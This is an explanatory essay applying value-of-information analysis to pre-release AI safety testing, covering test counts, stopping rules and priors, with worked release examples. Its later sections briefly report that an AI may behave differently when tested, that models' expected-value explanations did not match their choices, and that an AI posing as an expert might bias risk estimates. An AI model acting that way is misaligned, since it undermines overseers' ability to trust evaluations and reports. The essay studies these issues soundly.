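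Under such a framework, a developer has tested enough when the results put the model below the next tier by at least the margin. But the Code does not fix the size of the margin, and a wide margin can partly replace testing. A developer who has tested lightly can assume that the model is somewhat more capable than it appeared and add safeguards to match. Further testing is then useful mainly because it might show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If the safeguards are cheap, the developer may do better to add them and skip the further tests.

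Developers also have to decide how many attempts to give a model at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practice of eight developers with the Code's requirements. One entry describes flexible limits on the amount of text a model could use in cyber tests. It also mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

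The number of attempts can matter more than the number of tasks. If a model solves a task on 5% of independent attempts, it has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 99% chance in 100 attempts. Five attempts may be enough if an attacker has to carry out each one in a laboratory, but far too few if software can check the answers automatically.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends a procedure that would supply part of a value-of-information calculation. Before designing a test, evaluators should identify the decision it will inform, describe who might cause harm and how, work out which AI abilities would be decisive, and agree on the level at which each becomes dangerous.

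One example is an official deciding whether to allow deployment of a system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. If the official is worried only about programmers who already work there, evaluators can skip tests of general programming and of finding information about the target from outside, because these attackers don't need help with either. The important ability is moving through the internal network undetected. Skipping tests that could not change the decision is often the largest saving available.

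Gekker and colleagues also recognise that an evaluation can miss a dangerous ability or cause needless restrictions. Their procedure does not include estimating how likely or how harmful either error would be, so it helps evaluators choose what to test but not when to stop.

### Error bars

Once evaluators have chosen a test, they often set the number of questions by how precise they want the score to be. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a model that gets 60% of 400 questions right, this is 2.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% error bar extends 4.8 points either way. Halving the error bar takes 1,600 questions. Asking the same 400 questions four times each would not halve it, because repeated answers to one question provide little information about how the model would do on others.

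Many evaluators do not calculate error bars. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, criticises the habits of reporting a single score with no measure of uncertainty and testing every item the same number of times. His example is a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions per task and five repetitions, which requires a million responses from each model.

### Choosing more informative questions

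One way to reduce this number is to ask only the questions that best distinguish between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from educational testing. They assume that the probability of a safe response is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is how safe the model is, b is how difficult the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The information that a question provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). For a given a, this is highest when the model is equally likely to respond safely or unsafely. An adaptive test estimates θ after each response and picks the most informative remaining question.

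AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, but six per model, chosen by the adaptive method, were enough to rank models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with an average correlation of 0.91. On three other benchmarks, the method reached a correlation of 0.9 with 80% to 95% fewer questions. It was less useful on the remaining two. Random questions did about as well on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench, where about 556 of them were enough, while the adaptive method had not reached the target after 3,000.

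These results are about ranking models, but a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know whether it is too dangerous. A ranking doesn't show this, because all of the ranked models may be too dangerous, or none of them. The adaptive method also picks questions near the model's estimated level, whereas a developer who wants to know whether the model is above a particular danger level should prefer questions that are most informative at the danger level.

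Using past models to choose the questions carries a further risk. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed sets of questions for reuse, they discarded questions on which the models hardly differed. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, this would remove a question that no earlier model could answer. Such a question is useless for ranking the earlier models, but a new model that answers it correctly may have crossed an important safety threshold.

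### Stopping when the score is precise enough

Pilditch's own solution, published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, is to keep all the questions eligible and stop testing when the score is precise enough. His software, optstop, updates a probability distribution for the model's success rate as results arrive. By default, it stops when the interval that contains 97% of the probability is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It applies this rule to individual questions and to whole tasks. It can also stop when more data barely narrow the interval.

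To test the rule, Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions, and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the roughly 2,000 trials in each evaluation. On average, stopping early changed the score by 0.6 points out of 100. Evaluations with scores in the middle of the range needed the most trials, because their results varied more. An evaluator who had planned a smaller test would have saved less.

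A narrow interval can still miss the true value. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

A model that has failed every attempt may still succeed occasionally. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues for longer. If an evaluator starts with a flat prior and sees only failures, the interval shrinks to five percentage points after about 68 attempts, but this adjustment extends the test to about 350. Even then, a model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has about a 50% chance of never succeeding during the test.

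Whether that matters depends on what one success would allow an attacker to do. The factor of five roughly allows for the risk of missing rare successes, but it is the same for a harmless puzzle and a weapons task. In a VOI calculation, the amount of extra caution would depend on the size of the possible loss.

Pilditch prefers a precision target to rules that stop testing when there is enough evidence to choose between hypotheses, because evaluators often want to describe how well a model performs, and the same description can serve several purposes. A precision target is a reasonable choice for a public benchmark but is less suitable for an evaluation meant to inform one decision.

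### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a developer is choosing between standard and added safeguards. Added safeguards are better if the model succeeds at a certain kind of hacking task more than 50% of the time, and standard ones are better if it succeeds less often. The wrong choice costs £10,000 for each percentage point between the true success rate and 50%. Before testing, the developer thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

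If the developer chose now, there would be a 50% chance of being wrong, by an average of 25 points. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.5 × 25 × £10,000 = £125,000. With this prior, testing an odd number of tasks, n, is worth

EVSI = £125,000 × (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If each task costs £200 to run, the ENBS is highest with 23 tasks, which cost £4,600 and are worth £120,000. Two more tasks would cost £400 but add only £370 in value. After 23 tasks, the estimated success rate could still be wrong by 20 percentage points or more, but the developer will usually know whether the true rate is above or below 50%. Most mistakes will happen when the true rate is so close to 50% that they cost little.

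An evaluator who wanted a 97% interval no more than five percentage points wide would need about 1,880 tasks if the model succeeded about half the time. Those tasks would cost £376,000, three times the value of perfect information. The gap is even larger than the one between 306 and 1,181 patients in the validation study for the COVID-19 model.

But a precision target can also lead to too little testing. If the wrong choice cost £100 million per percentage point, the best number of tasks would be about 2,500, while the precision target would still require only 1,880. The best number grows roughly with the square root of the possible loss, so a loss 10,000 times larger justifies only about 100 times as many tasks.

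## What would the calculation look like for an AI model awaiting release?

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must choose whether to release it with its standard safeguards or with added ones, such as stricter filters and identity checks. The numbers in this example are invented, and round to keep the arithmetic simple.

Standard safeguards are better by $100m if the model is harmless, because added safeguards would block legitimate work and drive customers away. If the model is dangerous, standard safeguards are worse by $3bn, because criminals would do damage that the added ones would have prevented. The calculation needs only these differences, since any harm that would happen even with added safeguards doesn't affect the choice.

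The developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, though someone else might reasonably say 1% or 20%. The $3bn covers losses to everyone, including people who never use the model.

### The choice without a test

Compared with added safeguards, standard safeguards have an expected value of

0.95 × $100m − 0.05 × $3,000m = −$55m

So without a test, the developer should add the safeguards. Standard safeguards would be the better choice only if the probability of danger were below

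$100m / ($100m + $3,000m) = 3.2%

Perfect information would let the developer use standard safeguards if the model was harmless. There is a 95% chance of that, and the gain would be $100m. If the model was dangerous, perfect information would gain nothing, because the developer was going to add the extra safeguards anyway. The EVPI is therefore 95% of $100m, or $95m.

### What is an imperfect test worth?

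The developer has a quick test that flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of harmless ones (its specificity), assuming it can detect this kind of danger at all.

Of 2,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous and 1,900 harmless. The quick test would flag 90 of the dangerous models and 380 of the harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 19% chance of being dangerous. It would clear 10 dangerous models and 1,520 harmless ones, so a cleared model has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous. Since 0.65% is below the 3.2% threshold and 19% is above it, the developer should use standard safeguards if the test clears the model and added ones if the test flags it.

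Compared with adding safeguards to all 2,000 models, this policy gains $100m on each of the 1,520 harmless models that the test clears and loses $3bn on each of the 10 dangerous models that it clears. The net gain is $152bn − $30bn = $122bn, or $61m per model, which is the EVSI of the quick test.

The same calculation is standard in medicine. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas for the value of a diagnostic test, which apply here if a dangerous model takes the place of an ill patient and added safeguards take the place of treatment. Let p be the probability of danger, G the gain from standard safeguards if the model is harmless, and L the loss if it is dangerous. If the developer would otherwise add safeguards,

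EVSI = (1 − p) × specificity × G − p × (1 − sensitivity) × L

If the developer would otherwise use standard safeguards,

EVSI = p × sensitivity × L − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × G

If either formula gives a negative number, the developer should ignore the test, so its value is zero. Böttcher and Felder trace the second formula to an 1884 article by Peirce on the profit from predicting tornadoes. Peirce did not consider the situation the first formula covers, where tornadoes are so likely that people would take precautions even without a forecast.

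Under the first formula, a test can be worth running even if it increases expected harm. Without the test, the developer would never release a dangerous model with standard safeguards. With the test, this happens 0.5% of the time, at an expected cost of $15m, but the developer also gains $76m on average by avoiding unnecessary restrictions on harmless models. When the default is cautious, a more accurate evaluation is therefore valuable because it lets the developer loosen safeguards, and the people who would suffer the $15m of harm may not be the ones who receive the $76m.

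### A better test and the cost of waiting

The developer could run a more thorough test instead, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Quick test | Thorough test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless models cleared, out of 1,900 | 1,520 | 1,710 |
| Dangerous models cleared, out of 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 0.65% | 0.29% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 19% | 33% |
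| EVSI | $61m | $78m |

The upgrade is therefore worth up to $17m. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for choosing laboratory tests, shows how to divide such a gain between sensitivity and specificity. As long as the two results lead to different actions, each percentage point of sensitivity is worth a hundredth of p × L, which is $1.5m here, and each point of specificity is worth a hundredth of (1 − p) × G, or $0.95m. The five extra points of sensitivity are worth $7.5m and the ten extra points of specificity $9.5m. Although a missed danger costs thirty times as much as an unnecessary restriction, more than half of the gain comes from fewer false alarms, because harmless models are much more common.

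Suppose the thorough test is worth $17m more to the developer than the quick one but costs $4m more to run, and each week of delay costs $10m. If the thorough test delays the release by one week, the extra cost is $14m and the net gain is $3m. If it delays the release by two weeks, the extra cost is $24m and the net loss is $7m. The developer breaks even at a delay of about nine days.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. A short deadline may be reasonable if delay is this expensive, but a usage limit that stretches a one-week test to two weeks is hard to defend. In the example, the upgrade is not worth a two-week wait, so the developer would keep to the quick test. Without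 the limit, the upgrade would gain $3m, so the developer should be willing to pay up to that much for the extra capacity.

### Using both tests

The developer could run the quick test on every model and the thorough test only on models that the quick one flags. It would use standard safeguards for any model that either test cleared.

If the quick test flags the model, the probability that the model is dangerous is 19%. If the model then passes the thorough test, that probability falls to 1.3%, which is low enough for standard safeguards. The thorough test is worth $44m after a flag, so it is worth running even if it takes two weeks and costs $24m. The developer would need it less than a quarter of the time.

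| Plan | Net value with a one-week delay | Net value with a two-week delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick test only | $61m | $61m |
| Thorough test only | $64m | $54m |
| Quick test, then thorough test after a flag | $68m | $66m |

(The quick test causes no delay, and the table leaves out its running cost.)

Two weeks of thorough testing is therefore too expensive to do routinely but worthwhile as a follow-up. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* recommends the same order for tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score is a cause for concern.

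These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. Böttcher and Felder make the same assumption for medical tests but warn that real results may be correlated. Two AI evaluations may well share prompts, tools or blind spots. If the thorough test tended to repeat the quick test's false alarms, the second opinion would be worth less than $44m.

### Why higher stakes can make a test worthless

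Now suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of $30bn instead of $3bn, and nothing else changes. The value of the quick test falls to zero, although many people would expect it to rise.

The reason is easiest to see with odds. A 5% probability of danger is odds of 1 to 19. The quick test clears 10% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones, so a model that it clears has odds eight times longer, or 1 to 152. If the loss from a mistake is thirty times the gain, standard safeguards are justified only when the odds are longer than 1 to 30. Odds of 1 to 152 easily meet that threshold, but they fall short of the 1 to 300 required when the loss is 300 times the gain. In that case, the developer should add the extra safeguards whether the quick test clears the model or flags it, so there is no reason to run the test.

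A clear result on the thorough test makes the odds that the model is dangerous eighteen times longer, or 1 to 342, which is just long enough to change the decision. The expected gain from harmless models the test clears is $85.5m, and the expected loss from dangerous ones it clears by mistake is $75m, so the EVSI is $10.5m. That would barely cover one week of delay, leaving too little to pay for the test.

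Doctors face the same situation with tuberculosis. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* considers patients in Uganda who have HIV and whose sputum looked clear under the microscope. If a patient is already very likely to have tuberculosis, then even after a negative result on Xpert, a further diagnostic test, the probability will still be high enough to justify treatment. The doctor should therefore start treatment without waiting for the test.

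The value of a test depends on the size of the possible loss as follows, with the prior still at 5%.

| Loss if dangerous | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI, quick test | EVSI, thorough test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.3bn | Standard | $15m | $0 | $4.75m |
| $1bn | Standard | $50m | $26m | $38m |
| $3bn | Added | $95m | $61m | $78m |
| $10bn | Added | $95m | $26m | $60.5m |
| $30bn | Added | $95m | $0 | $10.5m |
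| $100bn | Added | $95m | $0 | $0 |

While standard safeguards are the default, a larger possible loss makes testing more valuable, because the developer can prevent the loss if the test flags the model. The default changes when the possible loss reaches $1.9bn. Beyond that point the developer is already avoiding the loss, so a test can help only by justifying standard safeguards, which becomes harder as the possible loss grows. The EVPI stays at $95m because perfect information never clears a dangerous model.

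In the earlier hacking example, a larger loss justified more testing because it made both kinds of mistake worse. Here it makes only one of them worse.

The extra value of the thorough test rises and then falls as the loss grows, from $17m at a loss of $3bn to $34.5m at $10bn and $10.5m at $30bn. High stakes can therefore justify a much better test, or no test at all, depending on whether any available test is good enough to change the decision.

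If releasing a dangerous model would cost $30bn, improving the quick test's specificity alone would not help. Even if the test never raised a false alarm, the 10% of dangerous models it cleared would cost more than releasing the harmless ones would gain. Improving the test's sensitivity is worth nothing until sensitivity reaches about 95%, after which each further point is worth $15m. A developer who judged each small improvement separately would give up before reaching 95%, like the car buyer who asked no friends because one opinion could not change her mind.

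Combining the tests can also help at these stakes, but the developer has to reverse the plan and run the thorough test only if the model passes the quick one. The developer then uses standard safeguards only if the model passes both. If the tests' errors are independent, only one dangerous model in 200 passes both, and the pair is worth about $61m, or about $50m after subtracting the cost of the thorough test and a one-week delay. The quick test adds a lot of value to this pair even though it has none by itself.

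This result depends heavily on the two tests' errors being independent. If every dangerous model that got past the thorough test would also get past the quick one, requiring a model to pass both would catch no more dangerous models than the thorough test alone. A developer who relies on several evaluations for a high-stakes release therefore needs evidence about whether they fail on the same models, as well as how often each one fails.

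### How strong does a clean result have to be?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives the same decision rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous, given the test result, are no higher than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from releasing an unsafe model.

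Kaur calculates how many prompts a model must answer without a harmful response before a regulator should release it. Suppose the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay. If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to half as many, 915 clean responses are enough to justify release. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.01% and the acceptable model's is again half that, the regulator needs about 92,000. The largest of the eight existing test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

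The rule sets how strong the evidence from a clean result must be, but the value of the test also depends on how often an acceptable model would produce a clean result. An acceptable model that responds harmfully to 0.5% of prompts has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 prompts without a failure, so the test would keep almost every such model under restrictions. A developer could do better by allowing a few failures and using more prompts, or by finding a test that separates acceptable from unacceptable models more sharply.

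Kaur also warns against judging a test by how often it succeeds in producing harm. In the worked example with a loss of $3bn, suppose a very aggressive test flags 90% of dangerous models, like the quick test, but also flags 85% of harmless ones. A clear result would reduce the probability of danger only from 5% to 3.4%, still above the 3.2% threshold, so the test would be worth nothing.

### When a flag changes nothing

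If the loss is again $3bn but the developer thinks the probability of danger is only 0.1%, the expected value of standard safeguards is $96.9m higher than that of added safeguards. The developer would therefore use standard safeguards by default, and a test can help only by flagging a dangerous model.

The odds of danger start at 1 to 999. A flag from the quick test shortens them to 1 to 222, and a flag from the thorough test shortens them to about 1 to 105. Both are longer than 1 to 30, so standard safeguards remain the better choice after a flag from either test. Almost all flags would be false alarms. The EVPI is only $3m, so no test that costs more than that is worth running, however accurate.

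| | 5% prior, $30bn loss | 0.1% prior, $3bn loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice without a test | Added safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Result that might change the choice | Clear | Flag |
| Odds at which the choice changes | 1 to 300 | 1 to 30 |
| Odds after that result from the quick test | 1 to 152 | 1 to 222 |
| EVSI of the quick test | $0 | $0 |

The quick test is equally accurate in both cases, but neither of its results would change the choice.

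In practice, few developers would see a flag for a dangerous ability and release the model with standard safeguards anyway. A developer who says the probability is 0.1% but would add safeguards after one flag is acting as if the probability or the loss were higher than stated. The developer might order another test. If both tests flagged the model and their errors were independent, the odds that it has the dangerous ability would rise to about 1 to 23, and adding safeguards would become the better choice. But with these numbers the pair of tests is worth only about $0.6m, while following up the quick test's flags would cost $2.8m on average.

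### Has anyone published such a calculation?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an EVSI calculation for the release of a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models). Several publications include parts of such a calculation.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial and, if there is a trial, use its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They conclude that taxing the expected harm would work less well, partly because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what each believes.

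The closest calculation for a named model puts a value on delay but not on testing. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask how long Anthropic should have given software defenders exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In their simulation, defenders try each week to find, patch and test flaws, while attackers try to find and exploit them. Each step's chance of success depends on which model each side has. Five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated these chances from published test results. For example, they put an attacker's weekly chance of creating a working exploit at 14% with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview.

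With two flaws in the simulated software, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, it was 12 weeks. Some head start was the best policy in 95% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty about the experts' estimates, but the best length is much less certain. The researchers set the weekly cost of delay at a twentieth of the damage from exploiting one completely unpatched flaw for a week. They chose that figure from the range in which the developer faces a real choice, not from a developer's accounts.

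No test result that could change the release decision arrives during the head start, so the calculation contains no value of information. But it does show that a delay can be useful in itself, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose trusted defenders could use the model during the thorough test, and this was worth $6m a week. The net cost of delay would fall from $10m to $4m a week. A two-week test would then cost $12m, and the $17m upgrade would be worthwhile.

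*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calculates how test results should change beliefs about whether an AI is misaligned. It starts with even odds and supposes that a misaligned AI would misbehave on 1% of tasks. After enough tests without misbehaviour, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. To decide whether that is low enough for release, a developer would also need to know the gain and the loss. The paper then questions the figure itself, because an AI that behaves strategically may act differently during testing.

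There are also new rules for when to stop testing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer can fix the failures it finds, leaving only the risk of kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. Their method calculates an upper limit on the probability that the next session will produce a new kind of failure. The statistical guarantee still holds if the developer checks this limit after every session and stops when it falls below a chosen threshold.

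The developer still has to choose the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1%, about 1,000 of the first million sessions after release could have a kind of failure that the tests missed. That might be acceptable for formatting errors but disastrous for deleted databases. A VOI calculation would set the threshold by comparing the cost of more testing with the losses it could prevent.

For a product already in use, *Reliability of AI Agents* sets out the whole problem, including the costs of failures, tests and repairs. In its simplified model, the best interval between tests is proportional to the square root of the cost of a test, and shortens as the agent's reliability drifts faster. The paper estimates the drift for an agent that conducts job interviews, but could not estimate the testing programme's value because there was no untested version for comparison.

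*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) applies the full calculation on a small scale, using a simulated controller that could run a test before choosing how to operate a device. In one case, the controller's default plan cost 8 units. A test costing 1 unit led it to a better plan, and the total cost, including the test, was 4.25 units. When setting up the device for each test added to the cost, the benefit could disappear on isolated tasks, just as the cost of delay can cancel out the value of a better AI evaluation.

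A developer might ask an AI model whether a test is worth buying. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models a choice similar to the one in the worked example. Successful deployment earned 100 points, failure lost 150 and cancelling scored zero. Before deploying, the model could spend up to 60 points on safety evidence. If any problem the evidence revealed would otherwise have caused a failure, the evidence was worth 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%, so a model that followed the arithmetic would reject evidence priced above 15 points at 10% and always buy it at 70%.

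The models were much less sensitive to probability than this. Raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the share of cases in which a model looked at the evidence by at most 21 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 looked 96% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48%, yet nearly all of their explanations used the language of expected value. A developer who delegates this decision to a model should check the arithmetic separately.

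### The inputs and their counterparts in a drug trial

According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, an analyst needs a model that turns inputs into outcomes and a probability distribution for every uncertain input. The release example meets both requirements, but only because its inputs are invented. For a drug trial, analysts can base most inputs on earlier trials, hospital records and published prices.

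The release example also has no value per patient to scale up, because the $100m and the $3bn already include everyone the model would affect. Scaling up would apply only if the test also informed other decisions.

| Input | Invented value in the release example | Counterpart in a drug trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Standard or added safeguards | New treatment or existing care |
| Uncertain fact | Whether the model is dangerous | How much better or worse the new treatment is |
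| Prior | 5% chance of danger (0.1% in one variation) | Distribution of the treatment's effect, based on earlier studies |
| Gain from the less cautious option if all is well | $100m | Net benefit of the new treatment if it is better |
| Loss from that option if all is not well | $3bn ($0.3bn to $100bn in variations) | Net benefit lost if the new treatment is worse |
| Common unit | Dollars, with no stated exchange rate for harm | Pounds or QALYs, converted at NICE's threshold |
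| Sampling model | Sensitivity and specificity: 90% and 80%, or 95% and 90% | Probability of each trial result, given the true effect and the number of patients |
| Relation between tests | Independent errors | Whether trials share the same flaws or biases |
| Cost of the study | $4m extra for the thorough test | Set-up costs plus a cost for each patient |
| Cost of delay | $10m a week | Health that patients lose while waiting for a better treatment |
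| Scale | One release, with all users included in the totals | Number of present and future patients |
| Response to the result | The developer always chooses the better option | Doctors follow the new recommendation |
| Attitude to risk | Neutral | Usually neutral |

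## Where would the prior probabilities come from?

The 5% chance of danger in the release example is made up, and a real developer would need a better source. According to *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, an analyst who has expressed the uncertainties as probabilities needs no further assumptions to calculate the potential value of learning more about each one. Much of the judgement therefore goes into choosing the probabilities.

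### How health economists build a prior

Priors are easiest to set for quantities that somebody has already counted. If 40 of 400 patients in a hospital registry had a side effect, an analyst can use a prior centred on 10% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. When several trials have measured the same thing, a meta-analysis averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise trials. The average and its standard error become the centre and spread of the prior. If the trials' results conflict, the prior should be wider, which is why the aneurysm researchers used the range in which a new study's result might fall.

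Some quantities have no data, such as how well a new drug will work after ten years. For these, the analyst asks clinicians for a best guess and a plausible range, and fits a distribution to their answers. In a Delphi study, the experts also see each other's answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

The evidence can support more than one prior. For the chemotherapy model, Iskandar considers three versions of the treatment's effect: one based only on trial evidence, one based on pooled evidence, and a conservative one that gives the evidence less weight. The patients' underlying risk of hospital admission can come from a registry or a trial. An analyst could defend any of these choices, but all of them start from patient data.

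### Why AI developers have less to go on

Evidence about a drug accumulates because every trial tests the same molecule, but a developer may replace an AI model within months, and findings about the old model may not apply to the new one.

The harms of advanced AI are also less familiar. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with those of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. For advanced AI, nobody can even list all the events that need a probability.

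*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from a workshop of 22 experts. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but they have no such records for the AI catastrophes that worry developers, because those have not happened. Records of smaller incidents often show that an attack took place without showing what AI contributed to it. As attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to observe the baseline, which is how often they would succeed without it.

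### Results from earlier models

Suppose a developer has released 20 models and none has turned out to be dangerous. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate of danger as equally likely, gives a 1 in 22 chance, or 4.5%, that the next model is dangerous. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point for someone with no information, gives 2.4%. The 3.2% threshold in the release example falls between these figures, so the choice between the two priors would change which safeguards are used.

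Both calculations also treat the next model as a random draw from the same population as the first 20, which is a poor assumption if each model is more capable than the last. The developer could give the old models less weight, as in the conservative version of the chemotherapy evidence. If each one counts as half a model, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8.3%. But the developer cannot tell from 20 safe releases whether one half is the right weight.

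Earlier models are probably a better guide to a new model's test scores than to its danger. Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model with skills useful for writing malware is also likely to have skills useful for evading detection. A developer who has seen some of a new model's scores can therefore make a reasonable guess at others.

### Experts and forecasters

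*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run in late 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures against it. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

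Forecasting tournaments had produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by the same year. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since one tournament counted only events that killed around 800 million people. The choice of people may account for more. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical base rate, such as misalignment.

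Even a prior taken from a single survey depends on how the analyst summarises the responses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A developer who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because that is the probability implied by picking a respondent at random and believing them. The median ignores how high the highest answers are. When asked a similar question, an audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50%.

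The wording of a question can matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey with some questions about AI automating all labour and others about AI doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The median dates differed by more than 69 years between the two wordings.

Past accuracy does not settle whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, experts did about as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more. This is some reason to suspect that superforecasters'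 estimates of AI danger are too low, though a person can misjudge benchmark scores without misjudging the risk of catastrophe.

VOI analysis needs forecasts that depend on what a model can do, and a few studies have collected them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimate and gave similar medians, but with high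 uncertainty. The two studies define the epidemic differently, so their rough agreement could be luck.

The most direct precedent for a VOI calculation is a set of forecasts about a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts and superforecasters predicted the results before seeing them and stated how different results would change their forecasts of biological risk. An analyst could combine these answers to estimate how likely the trial was to change a decision. Their risk forecasts moved noticeably closer together after the forecasters saw the results, but by then they had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have been conformity.

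### Building the estimate in steps

An analyst can split one broad probability into many narrower ones and ask for each separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The annual loss from each kind is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. If 100 attackers make ten attempts each in a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $200,000, the annual loss is $10m. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

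Experts estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of losses. In the release example, where added safeguards cost $100m, a developer could use the share of simulations in which the safeguards prevented more than $100m of harm as the prior probability of danger. The loss would also vary between simulations, instead of always being $3bn.

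The inputs are hard to get, though. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single kind of attack, each expert had to consider about 50 combinations of a risk factor and an AI capability. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its estimates.

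On the one attack that both groups assessed, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors like these multiply, so if all four factors are estimated at half their true values, the total is a sixteenth of what it should be. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's. The human estimates also became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which is a serious weakness when assessing a new, more capable model. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present.

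Jackson and colleagues also warn that a capable AI simulating an expert might recognise that it is helping to assess systems like itself, which could bias its estimates.

### Harms nobody has listed

A step-by-step model covers only the attacks its builders thought of, so its total may be closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate. The effect on a VOI calculation is more severe, because no test result can raise a prior probability of zero. A test for a danger with that prior will therefore always appear worthless.

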